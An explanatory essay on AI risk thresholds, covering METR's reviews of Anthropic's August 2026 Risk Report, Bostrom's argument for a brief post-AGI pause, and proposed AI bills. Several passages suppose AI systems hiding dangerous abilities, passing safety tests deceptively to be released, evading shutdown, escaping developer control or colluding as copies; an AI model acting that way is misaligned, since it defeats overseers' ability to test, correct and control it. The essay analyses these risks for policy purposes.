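Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed how likely the company's models were to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low". Its previous report had rated this risk "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

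METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of that rating on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

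Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This weakens the argument that monitoring would expose a conspiracy among copies.

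The reason for the low risk matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe because it has good goals, a more capable model with the same goals might be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, each improvement makes it less safe, and developers have to know which abilities would make it dangerous, and at what level.

Anthropic doesn't use AGI as that level. Its case starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, roughly the ability to do something harmful without anyone noticing. These capabilities are closer to Carlsmith's list of dangerous abilities than to any test of general competence. A model might become superhuman at hiding its actions while still worse than most people at managing a project. Anthropic also warns that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, which would leave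 little time to react.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from AI that does AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had become less sure of its own "low" rating for this risk because the models scored so well on its best research tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

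### Bostrom's case for a brief pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when to launch advanced AI, given that it might kill everyone. Bostrom declines to define "AGI" and "superintelligence" precisely because he thinks his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact distinction between them. He compares launching advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without better medicine. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

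His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when:

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

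This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average only to 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33%. People could also wait while researchers make AI safer, so these figures don't mean that they should accept a 97% risk.

Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting. He thinks safety research will speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and enlist its help.

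| Stage after AGI is ready to deploy | Safety progress | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | very rapid | weeks to months |
| 2b | fast | about a year |
| 2c | similar to the rate before AGI | several years |
| 2d | very slow | indefinite |

Waiting through the first two stages can reduce the risk a great deal. After that, the deaths from disease and old age during each extra year outweigh the added safety, at least on many of Bostrom's assumptions. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up AGI development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

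This advice requires a usable gap between when AGI is ready and when companies roll it out at scale. The existence of that gap depends heavily on how AGI is defined, which Bostrom leaves open. If "AGI" means a machine that roughly matches people, researchers could plausibly keep it in restricted conditions and study it for a year. But a machine that only equals today's doctors wouldn't by itself let people live for 1,400 years. Bostrom attributes those gains to superintelligence, so launching AGI would produce them only if it led to superintelligence fairly soon.

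If "AGI" already means superintelligence, the benefits are easier to explain, but the pause is much more dangerous. The researchers would spend the pause with a machine that, according to Bostrom's 2014 argument, might be able to take over the world and would have good reason to hide that ability.

His model of safety testing assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. But a superintelligence that recognised the tests and wanted its developers to release it might pass them all, and the model doesn't allow for this.

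The lower threshold therefore suits Bostrom's advice much better. He seems to have something like it in mind, because he imagines researchers "slowly ramping capabilities" during the pause. But even a human-level machine could shorten the gap if its developers used it to design a better one. To prevent that, they would have to limit its work on capabilities while letting it help with safety research, and hope that their competitors did the same. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

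### What proposed rules would cover

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is very close to Bostrom's definition and makes explicit that the machine must exceed even the best people.

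The statement therefore covers the machine in Bostrom's argument, but a company could build everything in the other three arguments without breaking such a ban. For example, it could run 300 million copies of an AI only as good as a skilled engineer. If Bensinger and colleagues are right that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, enforcement would also have to begin well before any machine met the description.

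In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which sets a much lower threshold. According to their summary, it would ban systems that "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities over a broad range of tasks. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

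The bill applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that many researchers would call AGI. The summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match, or how broad the range must be. Chen and colleagues think current models already have human-level general intelligence, so on their view the ban might cover products people use every day.

The Associated Press changed the threshold when it reported on the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which would exclude one that only equals people. The slip is small in a news story, but a court would need to know the exact threshold because violating the law could bring up to 20 years in prison.

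The clause on disempowerment fits Carlsmith's argument well, because it concerns dangerous abilities rather than general competence. It is less clear how the clause applies to Karnofsky's argument. Hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI might be able to overthrow people even though one copy couldn't, so whether the clause applies depends on whether the law treats the copies as a single system.

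Other proposals define the danger by the harm it could cause. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or switch them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This requirement responds to the worry that AI could evade a shutdown, but it would help only if people noticed the danger in time.

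Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block the launch of a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill could cover a narrow system, because its test is the potential harm rather than how the model's abilities compare with people's.

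| Proposal | Superintelligence | Many human-level copies | Superhuman at a few dangerous tasks | Cheap human-quality work | Narrow misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sanders–Casar bill, "match or exceed" | yes | yes | only if its abilities are broad | yes, if its abilities are broad | no |
| Sanders–Casar bill, disempowerment clause | yes | unclear | yes, if it could succeed | no | no |
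| Anthropic's draft | if officials find the risk | if officials find the risk | if officials find the risk | no | weapons and cyberattacks |

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest risk to cover with a rule based on harm, because no single model causes it and each step may look like an ordinary business decision. The "match or exceed" clause would cover it only by banning all machines that match or exceed human performance, including beneficial ones.

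A rule's timing matters as well as its definition. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. But Karnofsky's copies, like AI that does AI research, could start work inside the company before any release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

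Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, the regulator could ban fully automated AI research. It could therefore slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence without deciding whether a machine had reached either level. It would still need to measure growth, and for machines with uneven abilities, that measurement depends on how the regulator weighs one ability against another.

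The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately after the act became law, but most of the act's other measures would not begin for 18 months. If Congress had passed the act in December 2026, those measures would have begun in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.
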